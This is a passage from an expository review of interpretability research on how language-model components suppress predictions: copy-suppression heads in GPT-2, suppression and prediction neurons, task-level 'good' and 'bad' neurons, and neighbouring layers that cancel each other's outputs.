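- The query-key part limits which words the head can draw on. At each position, the researchers keep the contributions from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rates as the most likely next words, and replace the other contributions with averages.
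- The output-value part limits what the head can write. From each contribution they keep only the portion that lies along the unembedding vector of the token it comes from, and only if that portion is negative.

In the example, "love" is a likely next word after "and", so the first restriction keeps its contribution. The second restriction keeps only the part of the vector the head writes because of "love" that lowers the prediction of "love".

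They compared the model's predictions before and after this ablation using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi$ is the original set of next-word probabilities and $\pi'$ the altered set,

$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \sum_t \pi_t \ln \dfrac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t}$

It is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they diverge. The researchers averaged it over OpenWebText and compared it with the average when they replaced the head's entire direct effect with its mean:

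$\text{share explained} = 1 - \dfrac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{nothing kept}}}$

| Restriction | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Which words the head draws on | 95.2% |
| What the head writes | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

Most of the loss comes from the second restriction, perhaps because it keeps only the direction of the exact word, while the head also suppresses variants. The share was higher where the head mattered more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of predictions that changed most without the head.

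The 76.9% figure can overstate how much of the head's behaviour is explained, because KL divergence grows faster than the change in logits, at least while changes are small. In the earlier example, a promoter adds 3.0 to A's logit and a suppressor subtracts 1.8. An ablation that kept only half of the suppressor's pull, 0.9, would count as explaining 70% of the suppressor's effect.

The figure also depends on the choice of measure. KL divergence is insensitive to changes in the probability of very unlikely words, even when one of them is the right word. When the researchers measured loss instead, copy suppression explained 82% of the head's average effect but only 45% of the absolute changes, where improvements and harms can't cancel out. The head's direct effect worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them, and it is useful only because the improvements are larger on average.

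McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to all the heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest share explained, at 76.9%, but the share was above 50% for many of the others, so that figure should be judged against a baseline well above zero.

The measure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which the researchers found accounts for most of its effect on the loss. Part of the remainder goes through head 11.10, which is also a copy suppressor. Once 10.7 has suppressed a word, 11.10 has a weaker prediction to respond to, and if 10.7 is absent, 11.10 often does some of the suppression instead.

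### Does the prediction cause the attention?

The ablation also uses the head's actual attention weights. It shows that most of the head's effect comes from words the model is already predicting. It does not show that the head attends to those words *because* the model predicts them, which would make the head a reactive suppressor.

In a stricter test, the researchers recomputed the head's attention from the predictions alone. For each earlier word, they kept only the part of the current stream that lies along that word's unembedding vector. This explained just 25% of the head's effect, even though they placed no restriction on what the head wrote. When they added the directions of related words and fitted two adjustable numbers for every token in the vocabulary, the share rose to 61%. In the remaining failures, the head was usually attending to a capitalised word, and the researchers suspect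 their method missed cases of copy suppression there. But they could not say what else in the stream the head responds to, and *All's Fair in Love and Love* calls this the main limitation of the project.

The indirect-object task provides better evidence of cause and effect because the promoters are known there. Normally, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend more to the correct name than to the repeated one. McDougall and colleagues replaced what these heads receive from the name movers with the corresponding signal from a prompt with three unrelated names. Both heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference of only 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. They also added extra copies of a name mover's output to the stream from which the two heads compute their queries. The more they added, the more the heads attended to the correct name, even when they added only the part along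 the name's unembedding vector.

On this task, the negative heads suppress a name more strongly when the name movers promote it more strongly. This explains why removing the name movers does less damage than expected, since the suppression weakens too. The two negative heads account for 39% of this self-repair. Across ordinary text, the evidence that the head suppresses words in response to earlier layers' predictions is good but less complete, because part of what controls the head's attention is still unidentified.

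### A suppression feature in a sparse autoencoder

A different method later led to the same head. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder for every attention layer of GPT-2 small. The one for layer 10 has a dictionary of 24,576 features, of which about 16 are active at a time. It describes the whole layer, so nothing in its training favors features that belong to a single head.

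In layer 10, Kissane and colleagues found what they call suppression features, including one labelled L10.F1610. Such a feature strongly lowers the logit of a word already in the text. To find out what activates it, they split its activation by earlier position and found that the contributions came from earlier occurrences of the same word.

They could also trace the features to particular heads. The autoencoder's input is the outputs of the layer's 12 heads laid end to end, before the model's output matrix combines them. Each feature is a direction $d_i$ in this space, and can be cut into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices:

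$h_{i,k} = \dfrac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$

Head 10.7 had the largest share for the suppression features. This supports the earlier account, but the inspection was brief, and Kissane and colleagues did not ablate the features to measure their effect on ordinary text.

Autoencoders can also miss suppressors. When the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the logit difference on the indirect-object task fell for some layers but rose for the late ones. It would rise if the reconstruction preserved the name movers but lost some of the heads that work against them. The researchers suspected this but did not investigate further. The autoencoder may miss these suppressors because a feature for suppressing one particular name is rarely active, which leaves few examples to learn it from.

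They also estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. If so, a head with one main role across ordinary text is unusual, and the success with head 10.7 may not extend to most other heads.

### Similar heads in other models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key test on every head in GPT-2 medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly favoured the wrong name on the indirect-object task. The researchers also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

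On sequences of repeated random tokens, negative heads make the correct continuation less likely, the opposite of "induction heads", which complete such sequences by copying. McDougall and colleagues found that, across several models, the heads that suppressed the correct continuation also tended to suppress names in the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 ranked first for both kinds of suppression.

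*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that copy-suppression heads in Pythia have the opposite effect on the indirect-object task, where they help the model by suppressing the wrong name. The paper's proposed explanation is that both names are already strongly predicted when the heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the one that occurs more often. The same mechanism can therefore help or harm, depending on which word it acts on most strongly. Researchers who look for copy suppressors only among heads that make the answer worse will miss some of them.

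When a prompt contains a false statement, some heads favour the true answer. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al., 2025) attributes this to general copy suppression, because strengthening those heads can also inhibit correct facts.

### Why training would produce such a head

McDougall and colleagues offered several explanations and described them as speculative. They also warned that what a head is most useful for in the finished model may not be why it formed during training.

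One explanation is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 95% and is right 95% of the time. Raising the probability to 99% would reduce the loss by 0.04 when the word is right, but increase it by 1.6 when the word is wrong, if only one other word is possible. On average, the loss would rise by about 0.04. A head that restrains confident predictions could therefore reduce the loss. This is a more precise version of the "hedging" that Wang and colleagues suggested.

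There is some evidence that head 10.7 serves to reduce the model's overconfidence. Most heads concentrate the model's predictions, whereas head 10.7 spreads them out more than any other head. It also reduces a measure of overconfidence that most heads increase. (One sentence in the paper says that removing the head makes the model underconfident, but this contradicts the rest of the analysis and is probably a slip.) However, a head that corrects mistaken copying would produce the same results as a side effect, because it lowers the probability of words that the model was too sure of.

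In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained toy transformers with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP to sort lists of ten numbers. When neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were close together, one head learned to copy numbers and the other learned to suppress them. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged, but slightly increased the loss and made the predictions less certain. A suppressing head can increase confidence if it lowers the runner-up's score more than the right answer's. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that such heads raise or lower confidence to match how accurate the copying is.

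The comparison with GPT-2 is loose, however, because both heads of the toy model are in the same layer and attend to the same numbers. This makes the suppressor a rare example of the shared-input kind, and it can't correct a specific mistake the way head 10.7 seems to.

The second explanation is naive copying. Most words become more likely to appear once they have appeared before, so early heads may learn to copy words indiscriminately. Later heads could then learn to undo the copying where it is wrong, as in "love and love". Head 10.7 suppresses words like "the" and "of" least, which fits this idea. An earlier "the" or "of" barely changes the chance of another, so early heads have no reason to copy it and later heads have nothing to undo. But these words also have shorter unembedding vectors, which may mean that the model is rarely overconfident about them, so the calibration explanation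 predicts the same exceptions.

Two other explanations concern how OpenAI built and trained GPT-2. The model uses the same vectors to read words and to predict them, so each word starts out with a high score as its own successor, and a suppressor could cancel this. OpenAI also trained GPT-2 with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. A suppressor that weakens when a copying head is missing would make predictions steadier under dropout. EleutherAI trained the Pythia models without dropout and with separate vectors for reading and predicting. These models also contain copy suppressors, so neither feature can be necessary for copy suppression. Either could still strengthen it, which would fit the weaker effect in Pythia, but the comparison can't separate their effects because the models differ in both features.

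McDougall and colleagues suggested testing the naive-copying explanation by checking, at different stages of a model's training, whether the suppressors form together with copying. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* found roughly this in Pythia models. The name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, and copy-suppression heads emerged on the same timescale, though at varying speeds and strengths.

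*Copying Before Suppression*, which found that copying comes first, also traced how the suppressor then develops. After 2,000 training steps, the Pythia model with 160 million parameters preferred the repeated, wrong name and chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time. Meanwhile its loss on ordinary text was steadily falling. At this point, the head that would become the strongest suppressor gave less than 1% of its attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name, and its output hardly lowered that name at all. A thousand steps later its attention had reached 85%, and the model was recovering. (Each step covers about 2 million tokens, so both moments fall within the range of 2 to 8 billion.)

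The study then transplanted the head's weights from the end of training into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, which is 35% of the improvement from full training. In the models with 410 million and one billion parameters, the same transplant produced 68% and 41% of the improvement. So the early model already had most of what the suppressor needs to work, and much of what it lacked was the suppressor itself. Two GPT-2 models, trained independently by Stanford researchers, developed in a similar order. Replacing the future suppressor's output had almost no effect at step 1,500, but in the finished models it cut the logit difference by 1.9 and 1.5.

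This is the best evidence so far that suppressors form to correct copying, but it comes from one task. The study did not test whether its suppressors respond to the model's predictions, as head 10.7 does, or only to a name occurring twice. It also does not explain why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to correct, or the model may happen to learn the two in that order because of its training data. To tell which, researchers would have to change how copying develops during training and see whether suppression changes with it.

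## Neurons that raise and neurons that lower the same words

GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads but 98,304 MLP neurons, far too many to study one at a time, the way McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) sorted the neurons automatically by their weights. In the later layers, they found many neurons that raise a small group of related words and many that lower one. Some neurons raise the same words that others lower.

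### What one neuron adds to the logits

Each neuron adds its fixed output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the stream, scaled by its activation. If $w_{\text{in}}$ is the neuron's input vector, also fixed, $\hat{x}$ the normalised residual stream and $b$ a constant, the activation is

$a = \text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot \hat{x} + b)$

The GELU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron's direct logit attribution for token $t$ is therefore

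$\dfrac{a\,(u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}})}{s}$

The text affects only $a$ and $s$. The product $u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ is fixed for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. Since $a$ is never far below zero, the sign of this product shows whether an active neuron raises or lowers token $t$.

Neurons are easier to classify than heads because a neuron always affects the same words in the same proportions, and only the strength varies. Head 10.7, by contrast, can lower almost any word, depending on where it attends.

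### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three types of neuron by how these 50,000 effects are distributed. A prediction neuron raises a small set of related tokens and leaves the rest roughly unchanged. One example raises the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers such a set, for instance all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A partition neuron raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. One example raises tokens that begin with a space, which in GPT-2's vocabulary usually start a new word, and lowers tokens that do not.

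Three statistics separate the types. If $v_t$ is the effect on token $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the effects, the variance is $\sigma^2$ and the other two are

$\text{skew} = \text{mean}\left[\left(\dfrac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right] \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \text{mean}\left[\left(\dfrac{v_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right]$

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie very far from the rest, and the sign of the skew shows on which side they lie. An ordinary bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. The following made-up neurons have 50,000 tokens each, with random variation of standard deviation 1 in every effect:

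| Made-up neuron | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 1.0 | 0 | 3 |
| Raises 100 tokens by 10 | 1.2 | +1.5 | 17 |
| Lowers 100 tokens by 10 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 17 |
| Raises half the tokens by 2, lowers the other half by 2 | 5.0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis but differ in the sign of their skew. A partition neuron raises one set of tokens and lowers another. It has low kurtosis because no token is far from all the others, so it stands out only by its variance.

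### Where each type appears

Gurnee and colleagues applied these statistics to five copies of GPT-2 medium, each trained from different random starting weights. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the model, with a sudden shift at the very end to a much larger number of suppression neurons. All five copies show nearly the same pattern.

GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read and predict words, which could have caused this result. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which use separate vectors. The results were largely the same, though they don't include a separate count of partition neurons by depth.

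*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one copy, it searched the other four for neurons that were active on the same text, using 100 million tokens. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons had counterparts that matched far better than a random baseline. The paper calls these universal neurons, and almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Training therefore seems to produce these roles repeatedly, even though most individual neurons have no close match in another copy.

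These statistics measure only direct effects, so they miss a neuron's effects through later layers, which matter most for neurons in early layers. The counts also weight every neuron equally, whether it is active on most texts or hardly any, so they do not show how much pushing and pulling takes place.

### Opposite signs are not yet a connection

GPT-2 medium has several neurons that raise the probability of year tokens and several that lower it, so they are promoters and suppressors of the same target. The suppressors are also far more active when the next token is a year, which is when lowering that probability makes the prediction worse. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the suppressors become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many imperfect neurons into a better-calibrated estimate.

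Averaging over many neurons would reduce their errors, but this alone does not explain why some have the opposite sign. Subtraction helps if the neurons share the same errors. Suppose the promoters respond to years but also, wrongly, to other numbers, while the suppressors respond mainly to numbers in general. Subtracting the suppressors' signal from the promoters' would then leave a cleaner signal for years. This explanation is possible, but the study did not test it.

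After "She was born in", a suppression neuron might read the promoters' output, which would make it a reactive suppressor, or it might respond to "born in", as the promoters presumably do, which would make it a shared-input suppressor. Both explanations predict that the two kinds of neuron will be active on the same text, so finding them active together doesn't show that the suppressors respond to the promoters. The order of the layers doesn't show this either, because later neurons can read the output of earlier ones but don't have to.

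To establish the connection, a researcher could start with the weights. A promoter $P$ in an earlier layer directly changes the input of a suppressor $S$ by

$\dfrac{a_P\,(w_{\text{in}}^{S} \cdot w_{\text{out}}^{P})}{s'}$

where $s'$ is the size of the stream at the suppressor's layer. If this number is positive, the promoter makes the suppressor more active. But among thousands of neurons some will line up by chance, and the contribution may be tiny compared with everything else the suppressor reads.

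The stronger test is to remove only the promoter's output from the suppressor's input and see whether the suppressor's activation falls. It should fall further when the removed output was larger. If it barely changes, the suppressor is not responding directly to that promoter, though the promoter could still affect it through components in between.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a different connection. From the weights, they predicted that a neuron in layer 4 would make a head in layer 5 attend more to the first token, which leaves the head with almost no output. When they deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew, as predicted. They report no such test for the year neurons. Circuit tracing extends the idea to many neurons at once.

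### An opposing pair that changes confidence

One pair in the same model acts on $s$ rather than on particular words. Neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer, has very large weights but changes the logits less than any other neuron when $s$ is held constant. Most of its output is nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors, but it still makes the stream longer, which increases $s$ and so shrinks all the logits. For example, if A leads B by 3.0, doubling $s$ reduces the lead to 1.5 and A's probability from 95% to 82%, without changing the order of the words.

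Neuron 2882 in layer 22 writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between the two output vectors is −0.886, where −1 would mean exactly opposite). When Gurnee and colleagues forced neuron 945 to high activations, $s$ rose sharply and the predictions became less certain. Forcing neuron 2882 to high activations lowered $s$ and made the predictions more certain. They call neuron 945 an entropy neuron and neuron 2882 an anti-entropy neuron, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are.

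This is good evidence that two components push one quantity in opposite directions, but forced activations may not reflect normal use. In some cases, a higher activation of the entropy neuron even reduced entropy. The researchers also did not test whether neuron 945 responds to neuron 2882, which the layer order would allow.

### Suppression as a final stage

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, included prediction and suppression neurons in a broader account of what models do at each depth. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models still kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. From these and other results they propose four stages:

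1. In *detokenization*, the early layers join pieces of words and nearby words into larger units.
2. In *feature engineering*, the model builds up features of meaning but makes little progress towards the next word.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, from about the middle, many components turn those features into candidate words. Prediction neurons become common here.
4. In *residual sharpening*, the last layers narrow down the prediction, and suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons.

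Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of the model's depth and become rarer in the last 10% of layers, even though the prediction is still changing. In the better-performing Phi models, a family of small models from Microsoft, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is 5 to 8 times the shares in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia. Lad and colleagues did not isolate the reasons for differences between models.

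The 2025 revision of the paper covers 16 models from five families, adding Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, but it shows neuron counts only for GPT-2, Pythia and Phi. In Llama and Qwen, a neuron's weights are also a less reliable guide to whether it raises or lowers certain words. Each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, in which case a neuron that normally lowers certain words would raise them.

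The purpose of the late suppression neurons is less clear. Lad and colleagues suggest that they remove features the model no longer needs, lower improbable words and adjust the model's confidence. If they mainly remove leftover features, they are erasers, like the neurons in OPT that delete the current word, but some may be reactive suppressors if they adjust confidence. The finding on years fits poorly with the idea that they lower improbable words, because the year suppressors are most active when a year is likely.

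One experiment supports the idea that information about the next token drives these neurons. Researchers trained simple classifiers to judge whether the next token ends in "-ing" from the activations of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. The best single-neuron classifiers used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which has to predict the whole vocabulary rather than answer one yes-or-no question. The experiment also doesn't show how the neurons affect the prediction, because an activation can carry information about the next token without revealing the neuron's effect.

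In a second experiment, the researchers took a block of five layers and ran each layer twice. In the later half of the model, this made the predictions more certain, and at 80% to 90% of the depth it also improved benchmark scores. They read this as a sign of sharpening. However, running a layer twice repeats everything in it, including its heads and prediction neurons, and the benchmark scores improved at the depth where prediction neurons are most common. The result is therefore weak evidence about suppression neurons in particular.

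### Neurons that help or hinder a task

More recent work identifies opposing neurons by their effect on a model's test results. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) present NeuronLLM, a method that divides neurons into "good" ones that support a task and "bad" ones that hinder it. They borrow the idea from biology, where it is called functional antagonism. In the brain's control of movement, for example, one pathway promotes an action while another suppresses it.

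NeuronLLM uses multiple-choice questions with four options. Each question appears in three versions with the options in a different order, so that a lucky guess counts for less. For each version, the quantity of interest is the probability of the correct letter among the four,

$F = \dfrac{e^{z_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}+e^{z_C}+e^{z_D}}$

A neuron's score estimates how much of $F$ is due to that neuron. The method raises the neuron's activation from near zero to its actual value $\hat{a}$ in 16 steps, measures at each step how sensitive $F$ is to a small change in the activation, and multiplies the average sensitivity by $\hat{a}$:

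$\text{score} = \dfrac{\hat{a}}{16}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{16} \left.\dfrac{\partial F}{\partial a}\right|_{a = k\hat{a}/16}$

A positive score means that the neuron's activity makes the correct answer more likely. Li and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over five example questions per task, discarded neurons that had one of the highest scores on one question and one of the lowest on another, and kept the 100 neurons with the highest totals and the 100 with the lowest.

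They tested the method on LLaMA 2-7B, LLaMA 2-13B and Baichuan 2-7B, open models from 2023. The tasks were recognising the type of a name, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. To make a model worse at a task, they set good neurons to zero and doubled the activations of bad ones. To make it better, they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons at a time, at most 0.03% of the MLP neurons. The average changes in accuracy, relative to the original accuracy, were:

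| Model | Good neurons only | Bad neurons only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7B | −42.1% / +14.3% | −44.6% / +10.8% | −51.4% / +16.7% |
| Baichuan 2-7B | −46.0% / +19.3% | −28.9% / +19.3% | −54.2% / +22.8% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | −22.8% / +7.9% | −26.0% / +3.7% | −33.0% / +9.2% |

Changing random sets of 100 neurons had almost no effect, so the method clearly finds neurons that matter. In LLaMA 2-7B, the best mixture raised average accuracy from about 54% to 63%, or lowered it to about 26%. The lower figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the intervention may have damaged the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. Consistent with this, changing 100 neurons that the method had found for more than one task affected all four tasks.

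Li and colleagues take the mixtures' better results as evidence that good and bad neurons work together. But they tried every ratio of good to bad neurons in steps of 10%, including all good and all bad, and reported the best result. The best of these ratios will almost always do at least as well as either group alone. To show an interaction, they would have to compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects.

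NeuronLLM therefore shows that good and bad neurons have opposite effects on a score, but not that they push one feature in opposite directions. A bad neuron could reduce $F$ by lowering the correct letter's logit, raising a wrong letter's, or weakening a feature of the question that later layers need. The method does not project the neurons' output vectors onto the vocabulary or test whether good neurons affect bad ones. Some pairs might be push-pull circuits, but the evidence so far resembles that for the refusal neurons in *Perturbation Probing*, where each group also has its own effect on the outcome.

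The study shows how much the choice of target matters. An earlier method, QRNCA, selects neurons by the probability of the correct letter among all tokens in the vocabulary. On 300 questions about names, strengthening the neurons it selected raised the correct letter's probability by 139% on average, but also raised the wrong letters' by 106%. Many of those neurons evidently just made the model more likely to answer with a letter. With NeuronLLM's good and bad neurons, the correct letter's probability rose by 184% and the wrong letters' fell by 20.5%.

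Whether a neuron counts as good also depends on the task. In LLaMA 2-7B, the intervention that improved commonsense reasoning by 10.7% made sentiment judgements 18.3% worse, and the one that improved sentiment judgements, also by 10.7%, made commonsense reasoning 11.8% worse. In the classification by Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, a neuron that lowers years does so on every task. The two classifications also differ in how their neurons are spread across layers. Good and bad neurons occur in much the same layers, mostly in the middle and later parts of the model, whereas suppression neurons peak in later layers than prediction neurons.

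## Layers that cancel what earlier layers wrote

The heads and neurons described so far push the logits of particular words in opposite directions. Opposition also occurs between whole layers, when the output of one points partly against the output of an earlier one. Much of what early and middle layers write has no obvious link to any word, so researchers look for this cancellation by comparing vectors instead of logits.

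### Measuring cancellation

Suppose an earlier component adds the vector $a$ to the residual stream and a later one adds $b$. The fraction of $a$ that $b$ cancels is

$f = -\dfrac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of $a$. If $f$ is 1, the later component removes the earlier output completely. If $f$ is 0, the two outputs are at right angles, and if it is negative, the later component adds to what was already there.

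For example, let $a = (4, 2)$ and $b = (-3, 1)$. Then $a \cdot b = -10$ and $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 20$, so $f = 0.5$. The vector $b$ is the sum of $(-2, -1)$, which cancels half of $a$, and $(-1, 2)$, which is at right angles to $a$ and therefore new. The stream ends up with $(1, 3)$, which is half of the old signal plus the new one.

Many studies instead report the cosine between the two vectors, which is −0.71 here. The cosine also depends on how much the later component writes in other directions. If the new part were twice as long, $b$ would still cancel half of $a$, but the cosine would be only −0.45. The two measures have the same magnitude only when $a$ and $b$ are equally long.

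### An erased head in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues had found only hints of memory management. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* looked for a concrete case in gelu-4l. It measured how much of each component's output remained in the residual stream after every later step, using 300 samples of the model's training text.

The output of head 0.2 stayed almost fully intact through layer 1, but only 12% of it was left after the attention heads of layer 2 had run. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote against it. Together they cancelled a median of 91% of it, and in a quarter of cases they overshot, cancelling 113% or more.

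To test whether these six heads respond to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that determines what the six heads write, but left it in the residual stream. With this change, 91% of head 0.2's output survived layer 2's attention, up from 12%. Its removal therefore depends on the six heads receiving that output, as it does with a reactive suppressor.

The study's definition of erasure also requires other components to use the signal before it is removed. An earlier write-up added that later layers then reuse the same direction. The experiments show that the signal is written and then removed, but they don't test whether anything uses it in between. The case for memory management therefore rests mainly on timing, since the components in layer 1 could at least have read the signal before it was removed.

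### Why erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution treats each component's output as if it travelled unchanged to the end of the model. Suppose an early head writes a vector that happens to point partly towards "bottom", which adds 2.0 to that word's logit, and later heads erase most of the vector, which subtracts 1.8. The total of 0.2 is correct, but the attributions show the early head as a strong promoter of "bottom" and the later heads as strong suppressors. Erasure can therefore look like a push-pull circuit for "bottom", even if neither the early head's output nor its removal has anything to do with predicting that word.

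In gelu-4l, later heads regularly cancel part of what head 0.2 writes. The researchers took the model's two most likely next words at every position in 30 texts and measured how much head 0.2 seemed to favour one over the other. They measured the same thing for the part of the six later heads' output that depended on head 0.2. The two measurements were strongly anti-correlated (−0.70), and for every 1.0 that head 0.2 appeared to add, the later heads removed about 0.61 on average.

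They then built prompts to exploit this. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom" over "top", and direct logit attribution gives head 0.2 substantial credit. To test whether this credit depended on the prompt, the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times, and its attribution hardly changed. They got the same result on three other prompts, including one where "State" follows "I went to university at Michigan". When they did the same to the head with the highest attribution on each prompt, its attribution changed a great deal.

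This result also makes the memory-management account of head 0.2 less convincing. The head writes nearly the same thing whatever the text, at least along these four words' directions, and a constant signal can't store information about it. The signal may still be useful to the early layers in some other way.

The study recommends averaging attributions over prompts with different correct answers. A constant push towards "bottom" raises the head's attribution when "bottom" is right and lowers it when "top" is right, so its average contribution is close to zero. The study also recommends checking attributions with activation patching, which includes a component's indirect effects. The evidence comes from one head in one small model, and the researchers say it is unclear how far it generalises.

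### Features that appear and disappear in GPT-2 small

A vector can also contain several features with different fates. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, a post on LessWrong, followed individual features to see which layer writes each one and which layer removes it. It used a sparse autoencoder on the stream at each layer. For one prompt and one position, the author set each active feature to zero in turn, recorded how the features at the next layer changed, and kept only the largest effects that formed a chain across several layers. (Matching features between layers is a problem in its own right, which a later section covers.)

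The main example is "Copyright (C", which GPT-2 small completes with a closing parenthesis 82.3% of the time. The method produced one chain for text inside parentheses, two for words that begin with C, and one for acronyms. The acronym chain lowered two layer 11 features that one of the C-word chains raised, which makes these two chains a candidate same-target pair. The post has no further analysis of the pair.

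To test what the chains do, the author removed them on new prompts and compared the result with removing an arbitrary set of features from the same layers. The table shows the change in the probability of the model's top prediction, in percentage points:

| Chain | Top prediction | Chain removed | Arbitrary features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parentheses | ")" at 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
| C-words, first chain | "NET" at 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
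| C-words, second chain | "NET" at 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |
| Acronyms | "DI" at 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |

The chains for parentheses and acronyms pass this test, but the C-word chains fail it because removing arbitrary features damaged the top prediction just as much. This also weakens the case for the candidate pair, since one of its halves is a C-word chain.

The post describes the stream as a working memory where a hypothesis about the next word can be seen being written in and later "scrubbed out". But a chain can also stop because the feature is still there with an effect too small to be included, or because the next layer's autoencoder represents it differently. Showing that a layer removed the feature would require finding a component in that layer that writes against it, as the gelu-4l study did. Keeping only the features in the chains and deleting everything else produced nonsense,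 so the chains are far from a complete account of the prediction.

### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) report cancellation much more widespread than the gelu-4l result, which concerned one head. In most of the model families they examined, each layer tends to write against the layer immediately before it. They call this the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism.

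They define a layer's contribution $c_i$ as everything its attention heads and MLP add to the stream at one position. Then they compute the cosine between the contributions of two layers,

$\cos(c_i, c_j) = \dfrac{c_i \cdot c_j}{\lVert c_i \rVert \, \lVert c_j \rVert}$

and average it over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. If layers only added new information or reinforced what was there, the average should be zero or positive. For layers further apart, it mostly was. For neighbouring layers it was about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4.

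The effect appears in five of seven families of open models: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. It is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Where it exists, it is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers.

A cosine of −0.2 is large for vectors with thousands of dimensions, because two unrelated vectors are almost always close to a right angle. For random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of the stream in Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine has a standard deviation of 0.016. Real contributions vary mainly along 500 to 800 dimensions, which makes larger cosines more likely by chance, so Patrawala and colleagues also compared each layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's at a *different* token. The average cosine was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033. This comparison also rules out the explanation that neighbouring layers write constant vectors that happen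 to oppose each other, since the cosine would then be negative for mismatched tokens too. The correction therefore depends on the token, unlike the nearly constant write in gelu-4l.

Across tokens and layers, the cosines form two clusters, a large one around −0.2 and a smaller one around +0.1. The researchers count a correction whenever the cosine is below −0.1, roughly where the clusters meet. Most tokens in Llama 3.1 8B undergo between 7 and 13 corrections across its 32 layers. Newlines average 12.4, and "sustainability" averages 7.6.

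Numbers, dates and punctuation tend to have the most corrections. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend more on context, and in support they found about one extra correction for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. "Jul" and "Today" are near the top, but each occurs exactly 100 times in 100 documents with no variation. They probably come from a fixed header that opens every conversation, which would make each a single measurement repeated 100 times.

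MLPs do most of the canceling. Their outputs oppose those of the previous layer's MLP and of preceding attention layers. Attention outputs also oppose earlier MLP outputs but tend to reinforce each other.

### Whether the next layer responds

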